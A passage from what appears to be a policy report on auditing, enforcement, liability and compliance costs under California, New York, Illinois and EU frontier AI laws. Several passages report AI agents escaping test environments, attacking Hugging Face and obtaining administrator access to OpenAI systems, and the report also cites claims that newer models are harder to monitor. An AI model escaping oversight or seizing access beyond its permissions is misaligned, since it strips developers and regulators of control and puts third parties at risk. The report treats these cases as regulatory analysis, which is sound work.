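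Legislators also narrowed what an audit means. One version of SB 813 defined a covered audit as a check on whether a model met the state's minimum legal requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version refers to an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for compliance. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and more advanced safety standards. The final law has no such commission. Audits in California, as in Illinois, are now mainly checks on whether a company complies with the law.

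AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, certifications and methods, but it doesn't have to pass a test. The registry must include a notice that California doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

The law's conduct rules are more valuable than the list itself. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor:

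- can't audit a system or process that it helped to build
- can't assign someone who had a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months
- must report anything within the audit's scope that it couldn't examine
- must keep evidence for its findings for at least 10 years
- can't punish its own staff for reporting its misconduct.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards. The agency can investigate complaints about other auditors and remove them from the registry after giving them a chance to respond.

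An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at the company soon afterwards therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

These rules may fill some of the gaps in the Illinois Act. Both states require almost the same safety framework, so an auditor checking a California company's compliance with the Illinois Act would examine much the same controls that SB 53 requires. The Illinois audit would then arguably be a covered audit in California, and the auditor would have to register. But AB 1405 has a clause protecting audits under other statutes that take effect earlier, which an auditor could use to argue that the audit isn't covered.

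### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how the auditor checked each promise, because the effort can vary widely. To verify the 200 hours of testing, one auditor might read the company's summary, while another might compare the biologists' invoices with the computer logs and interview some of the biologists privately.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe the difference. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

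At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims, and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

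The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any company deception serious enough to affect their conclusions. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. An AI company could similarly show auditors a more carefully guarded version of its model than the one its customers or staff use. To rule this out, an auditor would need a reliable way to confirm that the two versions were the same.

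Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to carry out all three checks described above by verifying a company's claims, comparing its practices with its own policies and the law, and then judging those practices against the industry's best practice. The audits would cover subjects ranging from misuse and stolen weights to emotional dependence on AI, which Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out.

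As evidence that outsiders can help, the paper cites government testers in Britain and the United States, who found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is stronger evidence for testing models than for auditing compliance. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, some of which could gain business from an audit requirement.

The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. Its provisions on internal controls and confidential documents resemble the second level, but an auditor could satisfy much of the wording while largely trusting the company's statements. A simple amendment could require auditors to state in the report which level they reached, which would at least make a shallow audit easy to recognise.

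### Finding enough auditors

Nobody has an official count of the people qualified to audit frontier AI developers. California's registry may provide a rough one, but not before 2029. Brundage and colleagues say one of the most urgent problems is how to increase the number of auditors without lowering their quality.

Auditing frontier developers takes fairly few people. If there are ten large developers and each audit takes eight specialists three months, the audits need 20 person-years of work annually, which a single medium-sized firm could supply. Recruiting the specialists is difficult because they need to understand frontier training, computer security and auditing, and the companies under audit pay very high salaries for the first two skills.

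Independence rules further reduce the number of available auditors. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have recently worked for a developer or own shares in one. The Illinois Act requires the report to disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, so readers would at least know if an audit team included several former employees of the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms could share specialists by subcontracting or forming consortia, and they propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities.

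Public institutions could also train auditors. New York has helped fund the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which is public. A centre like this can develop tests and teach people to use them without depending on developers' fees. Auditors in Illinois may still depend on those fees, because developers there are free to hire a private auditor. New York's own frontier AI law doesn't require an audit.

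### When the company chooses and pays

Illinois auditors, like the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill, will depend for repeat business on the companies they check. Financial auditors have long had the same problem. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services, including consulting. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the other services auditors can sell to their audit clients and creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

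A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much better evidence than a single scandal. Gujarat required many factories to have an annual pollution audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year test of a different system, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

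Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two roughly equal groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, they randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians revisited some of the factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its auditors in 2015.

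This is strong evidence that letting firms choose and pay their own auditors can corrupt audits, and that a different arrangement can fix the problem. Because the researchers made several changes at once, it is harder to know how much each one mattered. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat visits.

The experiment also relied on a quantity that two people could measure independently, so a second technician could catch an auditor's false reading the following week. A second team could likewise check some parts of a frontier AI audit, such as the hours of testing and who had access to the weights. But if an auditor concludes that a company's safety officer has real authority, no instrument can show that the conclusion is wrong.

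The small number of AI developers makes other parts of the Gujarat system harder to copy. A regulator overseeing hundreds of factories can notice when one auditor's results are suspiciously good. If three auditors split six developers evenly, each would have only two clients, too few for the regulator to tell whether favourable reports reflect leniency. Random assignment might also match a company with an auditor that doesn't understand its technology.

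However, a small market makes it more important to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. An auditor with two equal clients loses half its income if one leaves, compared with 1 percent for an auditor with 100. Central payment would work as well for six companies as for 473. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, so its legislature could fund audits the same way and let the state pick from a list of competent auditors.

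Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors. They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, make staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and set up a body with government-approved standards to supervise the auditors. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for the easiest audit. Of these measures, the Illinois Act includes only a requirement that auditors report conflicts of interest.

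### Objections to mandatory audits

Audits cost money and take up staff time that could go to making models safer. Under the same assumptions as before, a three-month audit by eight specialists at $40,000 a month each would cost $960,000, less than 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois would cover. The company's own engineers would also have to find documents and answer questions, although an annual audit doesn't hold up a release. Brundage and colleagues accept that some burden will always remain. They point out that if audits are voluntary, careful companies bear this burden while careless rivals avoid it, which is a good reason to apply the duty to every large developer.

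Auditors could also leak secrets. Someone who has read a developer's unredacted security plans would be a useful target for a foreign intelligence service. Companies already manage a similar risk when they give security testers access to their systems or show potential buyers their accounts, and the restrictions Illinois allows on copying and note-taking should help. But those restrictions make the audit harder to check afterwards. They may also conflict with California's rule that a registered auditor keep the evidence for its findings for 10 years. A secure archive that the auditor controls could satisfy both states' rules, if developers agreed to it.

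The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, it argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a registry would encourage inconsistent work and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses couldn't function without audited accounts. But accountants have had more than a century to agree on what good accounts look like, so the Chamber's objection is reasonable when auditors must judge whether a framework is adequate or a model is safe. The objection is weaker for compliance, because an auditor doesn't need a theory of AI safety to check whether 200 hours of testing took place.

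An audit that checks only compliance could still become a formality. If a developer's framework promises "appropriate" testing, an auditor can find that almost any testing complies. Illinois requires auditors to assess internal controls in detail, which gives them one way around this problem. An auditor could report that nobody at the company had defined "appropriate" or had the authority to stop a release. Even if that finding didn't show a breach, it might embarrass the developer into writing a clearer promise.

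False assurance may be the most serious danger of audits. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, regularly approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the manufacturer had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its founder admitted that staff had hidden the evidence before the auditors' visits. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants, many of them presumably reassured by the certification mark. TÜV checked the manufacturer's procedures, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier in this role had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants.

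A clean audit in Illinois could mislead people in the same way, because many readers will take it to mean that the model is safe. Surprise inspections would make it harder for a company to behave well only while its auditor is watching, but the Act doesn't provide for them. It would also help if the audit report prominently stated what the auditor didn't check and when the report expires. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. For example, an audit that a company passed in March shouldn't reassure anyone about a much more capable model it releases in May.

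## Penalties, regulators and liability

An Illinois auditor can report that a developer broke its promises but can't punish it. In the United States, punishment is mainly up to state attorneys general, and in the EU it is up to the European Commission. For the largest companies, the Commission's maximum fine is more than a thousand times California's.

### The maximum penalties

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A violation can be a missing or inadequate document, an unreported incident, a false statement or a breach of the developer's own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring a case. New York will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review, and Illinois has set the same amounts.

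The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the 7 percent maximum sometimes quoted in news reports applies to practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring.

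| Regime | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $47 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | About 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | About 0.002% |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | About 0.006% |
| EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% or slightly more | 3%, or $1.41 billion |

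Besides fining a company, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. Losing its European customers for a few months could cost a large developer more than a fine. SB 53's penalty clause, by contrast, provides only for monetary penalties.

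That clause also names only large frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue has some duties too, but SB 53 sets no penalty for ignoring them. The Attorney General might still be able to sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that are unlawful under another statute and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and a court order to stop. The start-up would reply that legislators deliberately left it out of the penalty clause. The Attorney General's argument seems better, because the Legislature wrote that SB 53 doesn't limit remedies under existing law, but no court appears to have decided the point. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue a frontier developer of any size.

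New York has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for certain failures to file its disclosure statement, or for false information in it. A company that ignored the requirement for a year would owe $365,000, although the state must first give it notice and a hearing.

### Whether breaking the law pays

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) provides the standard way to think about deterrence. A company that cares only about money will obey a law if

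p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the authorities catch and penalise a breach, F is the fine, and G is the company's gain from the breach. If the authorities penalise only one breach in five, the fine has to be more than five times the gain to deter the company.

Suppose the developer that promised 200 hours of testing by outside biologists has $47 billion in annual revenue and expects its new model to add 10 percent, or about $90 million a week. Skipping the last 50 hours would let it release the model a week early. Most of the money would have arrived a week later anyway, so assume the real gain is only $9 million. With a one-in-five chance of a penalty, California's maximum fine has an expected cost of $200,000. The fine would have to exceed $45 million to make the breach unprofitable.

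The EU's maximum fine has an expected cost of $282 million, which is easily enough, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. The largest fine so far under the EU's data protection law was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023. That was about 1 percent of Meta's revenue the previous year, and the law allowed 4 percent. A 1 percent fine would still have an expected cost of $94 million in this example.

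Even the EU's fines may be too small to deter violations when compliance is very expensive. Holding the same model back for six months could cost the developer up to $2.35 billion, more than the maximum fine. In that case, the Commission's power to take a model off the market matters more, because it removes the gain from breaking the law as well as adding a cost.

The probability of detection is also hard to raise when a company doesn't know about its own failures. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has claimed that it learned of its agents' escape only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

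### Reputation, court orders and repeated violations

A fine is usually only part of what a company loses. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that had faced enforcement action for misstating their accounts. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), they estimated that the damage to a company's reputation was about 7.5 times all legal penalties combined. At that ratio, a developer fined $1 million would lose $8.5 million in total, close to the $9 million gain in the example, but only if the authorities caught it.

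The ratio probably doesn't carry over to catastrophic risk. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) that polluters' share prices fell by roughly the amount of their legal penalties, with little sign of a separate loss of reputation. This is probably because a fraudulent company's investors and customers stop trusting it, whereas pollution mostly harms people who never did business with the polluter. Similarly, customers may leave a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but keep using a model that writes excellent software even after learning that its developer skipped a pathogen test. Reputation should therefore be a stronger deterrent against failures that harm users than against risks to other people. It may matter more to employees than to customers, since many AI researchers care about safety and can easily find another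 job.

Repeated violations could raise the total considerably. A developer in New York that broke ten promises for each of three models might owe $1 million for the first breach and $3 million for each of the other 29, or $88 million in all. The total depends on how a court counts violations. SB 53 doesn't specify whether one missed test is a single violation or a new one every day the model stays on sale.

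An old consumer law with a small penalty per violation can cost a company far more than a new AI law with a large one, if a court counts many violations. In 2020, a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the judge counted about 275,000 violations in the company's marketing and other communications. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million.

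A court can also issue an injunction requiring a company to fix its test environment before it resumes testing, and a company that disobeys risks further penalties for contempt. In his suit over the Hugging Face hack, Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, the Associated Press reports. Giving up the profits would reduce G in Becker's formula to zero, so even a small fine would deter violations if detection were certain. But it would be very hard to work out how much of OpenAI's profit came from poorly monitored tests.

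### The enforcement bodies

Under SB 53, companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The office can't fine anyone, so any penalty depends on the Attorney General, Rob Bonta. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Reuters interview, reports that in February 2026 Bonta was building an in-house programme on AI oversight and accountability. Neither office appears to have published how many people work on frontier AI, though the complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta.

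California also benefits financially from the AI industry it regulates. Companies in the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This benefit could make a future attorney general more cautious, although it didn't stop Bonta from suing OpenAI.

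New York has created a specialised regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can write regulations, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so the state can fill gaps in the law without new legislation. Mark Gilman, formerly the top lawyer at an AI compliance company, became the office's first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to carry out the RAISE Act but hasn't said how large the team will be, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*.

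Large developers must pay assessments towards DIGIT's costs. If eight companies split the $10.4 million equally, each would owe $1.3 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. But a company with $47 billion in annual revenue takes in $10.4 million about every two hours. Funding a regulator this way makes its budget less vulnerable to spending cuts. Because payment is compulsory, a company also can't threaten to take its money elsewhere, as it could with a private auditor.

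The new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and other capital, will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. This help could matter a lot in the early years, while DIGIT is still hiring.

On 17 November, New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI laws. It will belong to her office's Economic Justice Division and give technical advice to investigators elsewhere in the office (Crowell & Moring, *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026). The office was still hiring lawyers for the unit in late November (Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026). James had already asked AI workers in September to report dangerous or illegal conduct confidentially.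 Until the RAISE Act takes effect, she can use laws on data security and computer hacking (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*).

The EU's AI Office is the largest of these bodies. According to the Commission, the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. A panel of independent scientists advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks. In July 2026, an amendment made the office solely responsible for supervising certain AI products whose makers also built the underlying model. It also let the office inspect companies and charge them for each day they fail to comply.

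### Enforcement up to December 2026

As far as public records show, nobody had fined a developer under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models by early December 2026. New York and Illinois can't impose their penalties until their laws take effect in January.

The Commission gained its powers on 2 August, and on 1 September it said it had sent requests for information about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* describes these requests as a step before any formal investigation. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the two companies had already told the Commission privately about their hacking incidents before announcing them.

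In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November it had asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, according to a spokesperson, the new questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also wanted more detail on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

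It is uncertain whether the Commission could win a case about these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. That position would be easier to defend for a model the company already sold in Europe than for an experimental one, because the Act focuses on models placed on the market.

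In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluating models, fining companies and removing models from the market. They also ask the EU to check more of what companies report about themselves, such as their compute use and test results. The second request seems more urgent, because a fine is hard to justify without evidence the regulator has checked.

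California has gone further than the EU by suing OpenAI, though under older laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that a group of them obtained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and the company told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). His complaint six weeks later accused it of stonewalling.

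Other states have taken a similar approach, relying mostly on general consumer protection law. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT conversations, and a few have taken or are considering action over AI agents that broke into websites. Under these laws, a state doesn't have to show a catastrophic risk, but it must show misleading statements, unfair conduct or actual harm. Laws such as SB 53 are more useful when a company has broken a safety promise but nobody has been hurt yet.

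### Liability for harm

Courts can also make a developer pay the people it harms. Some opponents of regulation see this as a substitute for it. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and officials don't have to decide in advance which precautions it should take.

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and it costs less to administer because courts act only after harm has happened. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm or might never be sued. Frontier AI developers do know more than officials, but the harm from a catastrophe could easily exceed their assets and be hard to trace to them, so Shavell's analysis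 supports using both.

Negligence is the usual basis for a claim in American law. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The main argument for negligence is that a careful company doesn't have to pay, so it has a reason to be careful but needn't fear every misuse of its product. Hugging Face would have a simpler claim than most, because it can identify the attacker and has records of what happened. After a pandemic, it might be impossible to prove that a terrorist relied on one company's model rather than on a textbook. The developer could also argue that the terrorist's crime, rather than its own carelessness, caused the deaths.

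Strict liability holds a defendant responsible for harm even if it took reasonable care. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the English courts held a mill owner liable when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been personally negligent. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. If they extended it to frontier AI, a developer would have to consider not only how carefully to train a risky model but whether to train it at all. Critics reply that the developer would also pay for harms it could do little to prevent, which might discourage it from releasing useful models or publishing weights.

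A revised EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't use the directive.

Strict liability still fails when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A precaution that costs $300 million and removes the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the company. A larger award after the disaster wouldn't help, because the company would already be bankrupt.

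Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests making developers pay for such risks through punitive damages when their conduct causes modest harm but could have caused a catastrophe. If the conduct in the example above also had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident, punitive damages of $10 billion after that accident would give the developer an expected cost of $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe.

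Weil's proposal is a good answer to the problem of bankruptcy, and the Hugging Face hack is the kind of incident Weil has in mind. However, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would mean a tenfold error in the damages. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm, so the proposal would probably need legislation to get round this limit.

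### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy insurance, as most places require of drivers. Victims would then have someone to collect from if the developer went bankrupt. Insurers that charged careless companies more would also give every developer a reason to improve before anything went wrong. They could also inspect developers in ways a small regulator can't.

Insurers are good at pricing frequent events, such as car crashes, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims on the same day, so an insurer couldn't spread the risk across its customers. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

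Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. If an insurer pays for expensive research into safeguards, its competitors may copy the results. It may therefore be cheaper to limit what a policy covers than to inspect what the customer does.

Compulsory insurance would work best for AI accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars, judging by its use in nuclear power. American reactor operators must carry $500 million in private cover per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all reactors contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others, and a similar arrangement might suit a handful of AI developers. But the operators' liability stops at that total, and taxpayers or victims bear the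 rest. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

### Legal protection in exchange for compliance

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a specified standard. Supporters argue that this rewards careful companies and gives them certainty, so they might accept stricter standards than a legislature would impose. California's bill on approved verifiers included a safe harbour, but lawmakers removed it before the bill passed. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave other legal claims intact, so a company can comply fully with them and still have to defend a negligence suit.

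The value of a safe harbour depends on the standard and on who checks it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter because federal regulators had approved the device. The court noted that the regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application of this kind. Nobody reviews and approves a safety framework in California. If following the framework gave a developer the same protection, the developer would in effect set the conditions for its own immunity.

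A safe harbour could also discourage a company from fixing a danger that the standard overlooked. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risk, because a disaster at a fully compliant company would probably involve such a danger. A more limited safe harbour could protect a compliant company only from punitive damages, and only if it had disclosed everything it knew about the risk. Victims could then still claim compensation, and a developer that failed to disclose a newly discovered danger would lose its protection.

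## What compliance costs and how the burden is kept down

Complying with the law costs a developer money even if it is never fined, because it has to pay people to write documents, test models and answer an auditor's questions. It may also have to release a model later than it wanted or reveal something useful to a rival. The losses from delay and disclosure are harder to measure and could be much larger.

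### The parts of the burden

The table gives rough, illustrative figures for a developer with $47 billion in annual revenue that releases three frontier models a year. They assume that each specialist costs $40,000 a month, and they are not estimates of what any company spends.

| Part of the burden | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and documents | Five people all year | $2.4 million a year |
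| Testing | Ten people for three months on each model | $3.6 million a year |
| Independent audit | Eight people for three months | $960,000 a year |
| Regulator's costs | An eighth of New York's $10.4 million budget | $1.3 million a year |
| Delay | One week | $9 million per release |
| Exposure of secrets | A rival or thief learns something valuable | Unknown |
| Legal uncertainty | Legal advice, and more caution than the law requires | Unknown |

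The first four rows add up to about $8.3 million a year, less than 0.02 percent of the company's revenue. Delaying one model by a week would cost more than all four together. California, New York and Illinois avoid most of the cost of delay by letting developers publish their reports on the day of release.

A legal duty adds to a company's costs only if it requires work the company wouldn't otherwise do. If a developer would have spent $3.6 million on testing anyway, a legal duty to test adds no cost unless the developer later wants to test less.

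The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to SB 53 in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. Their main complaints included that hackers might steal the summaries of internal risks that developers send to the state, and that employees and companies would disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger", especially in research. They also objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

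A correction period would suit paperwork errors better than skipped safety tests. A company that leaves the supported languages out of a transparency report can add them in an afternoon, and nobody is worse off, but running a promised pathogen test late doesn't undo the weeks in which customers used the untested model. Legislators could have allowed corrections for missing paperwork only. SB 53 instead makes the penalty depend on the severity of the violation, which should protect companies from large fines for trivial errors but leaves them to guess how the Attorney General will judge severity.

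### Estimates for frontier rules

The closest thing to an official American estimate of the compliance burden is for a rule that never took effect. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from companies planning training runs above 10^26 operations or building very large computing clusters. The companies would also have had to answer the bureau's questions about security and test results within 30 days. According to the Federal Register (2024), the bureau expected this to take the companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and thought zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

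*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies, which gives 333 hours each. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, or about half of one person's working year. The US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the bureau that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. She is the chief executive of Pundi X, which helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so she had no obvious inside knowledge of frontier training.

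Will Rinehart, a critic of these laws at the American Enterprise Institute, asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with the bureau's rule in its first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Rinehart sees the results as a sign that official estimates are too low, although for this rule one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another was close to it.

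Rinehart (2025) used a similar method on New York's bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These estimates were for a stricter version of the bill than the one that became law, because it required regular outside audits and banned unreasonably risky releases.

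This is weak evidence. No company had yet complied with such a law, so the chatbots had no records to draw on and could only produce plausible guesses. But official estimates aren't very reliable either. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The GAO examined 200 official paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

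At $500 an hour, roughly what a company might pay an outside lawyer, the highest estimate of hours for New York's bill implies a rough cost of $1.4 million. That is about 0.3 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier and 0.003 percent for one with $47 billion in revenue. So a critic's highest figure for a heavier bill is small relative to the revenue of the companies it would bind, as long as compliance doesn't delay their releases.

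Fortune's opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) claims a much larger figure, that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems. It attributes the figure to unnamed "industry estimates", and its examples are rules about hiring tools and privacy. For a frontier developer that spends $10 billion a year on AI, 17 percent would be $1.7 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a law that mainly requires a framework, some reports and an anonymous complaints channel.

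SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but no frontier developer appears to have published what it has spent on complying with it. A company could resolve much of the argument over compliance costs by publishing its own figures.

### Small companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Many compliance costs, such as the cost of writing a framework, are about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a regime costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02 percent. The larger company might even welcome a law that its smaller rivals struggle to afford.

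The best evidence on compliance costs comes from financial reporting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Section 404 requires the managers of every listed company to assess its internal financial controls each year. Larger companies must also pay an outside auditor to check that assessment. Frontier AI laws that combine a company's own framework with an independent audit have much the same structure.

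GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 96 companies between 2019 and 2023. When companies grew out of their exemption from the auditor's check, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, and then generally levelled off. Larger companies paid more in total but less relative to their size. The sample was too small to represent all listed companies.

An older comparison shows a bigger gap. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports that in 2006, companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while those worth over $1 billion paid 13 cents. Most companies that small didn't yet need an auditor to check their controls, so the gap mainly reflects the fixed cost of any audit.

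Some small companies left the stock market. A RAND Corporation study, reported by Insurance Journal (2006), compared American companies with similar foreign ones. It found that in the first year after the Act passed, small listed companies became 53 percent more likely to sell themselves to private buyers, who didn't have to comply with it. The increase was limited to companies worth less than about $20 million and had disappeared after five quarters.

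Companies can also avoid a rule by staying small. If an expensive duty begins when a company's publicly held shares are worth $75 million, researchers should find unusually many companies just below that threshold and unusually few just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found no bunching there from 1993 to 2002 and a modest amount after the Act passed, nearly all of it before 2010. The paper concludes that these results cast some doubt on claims of a heavy burden.

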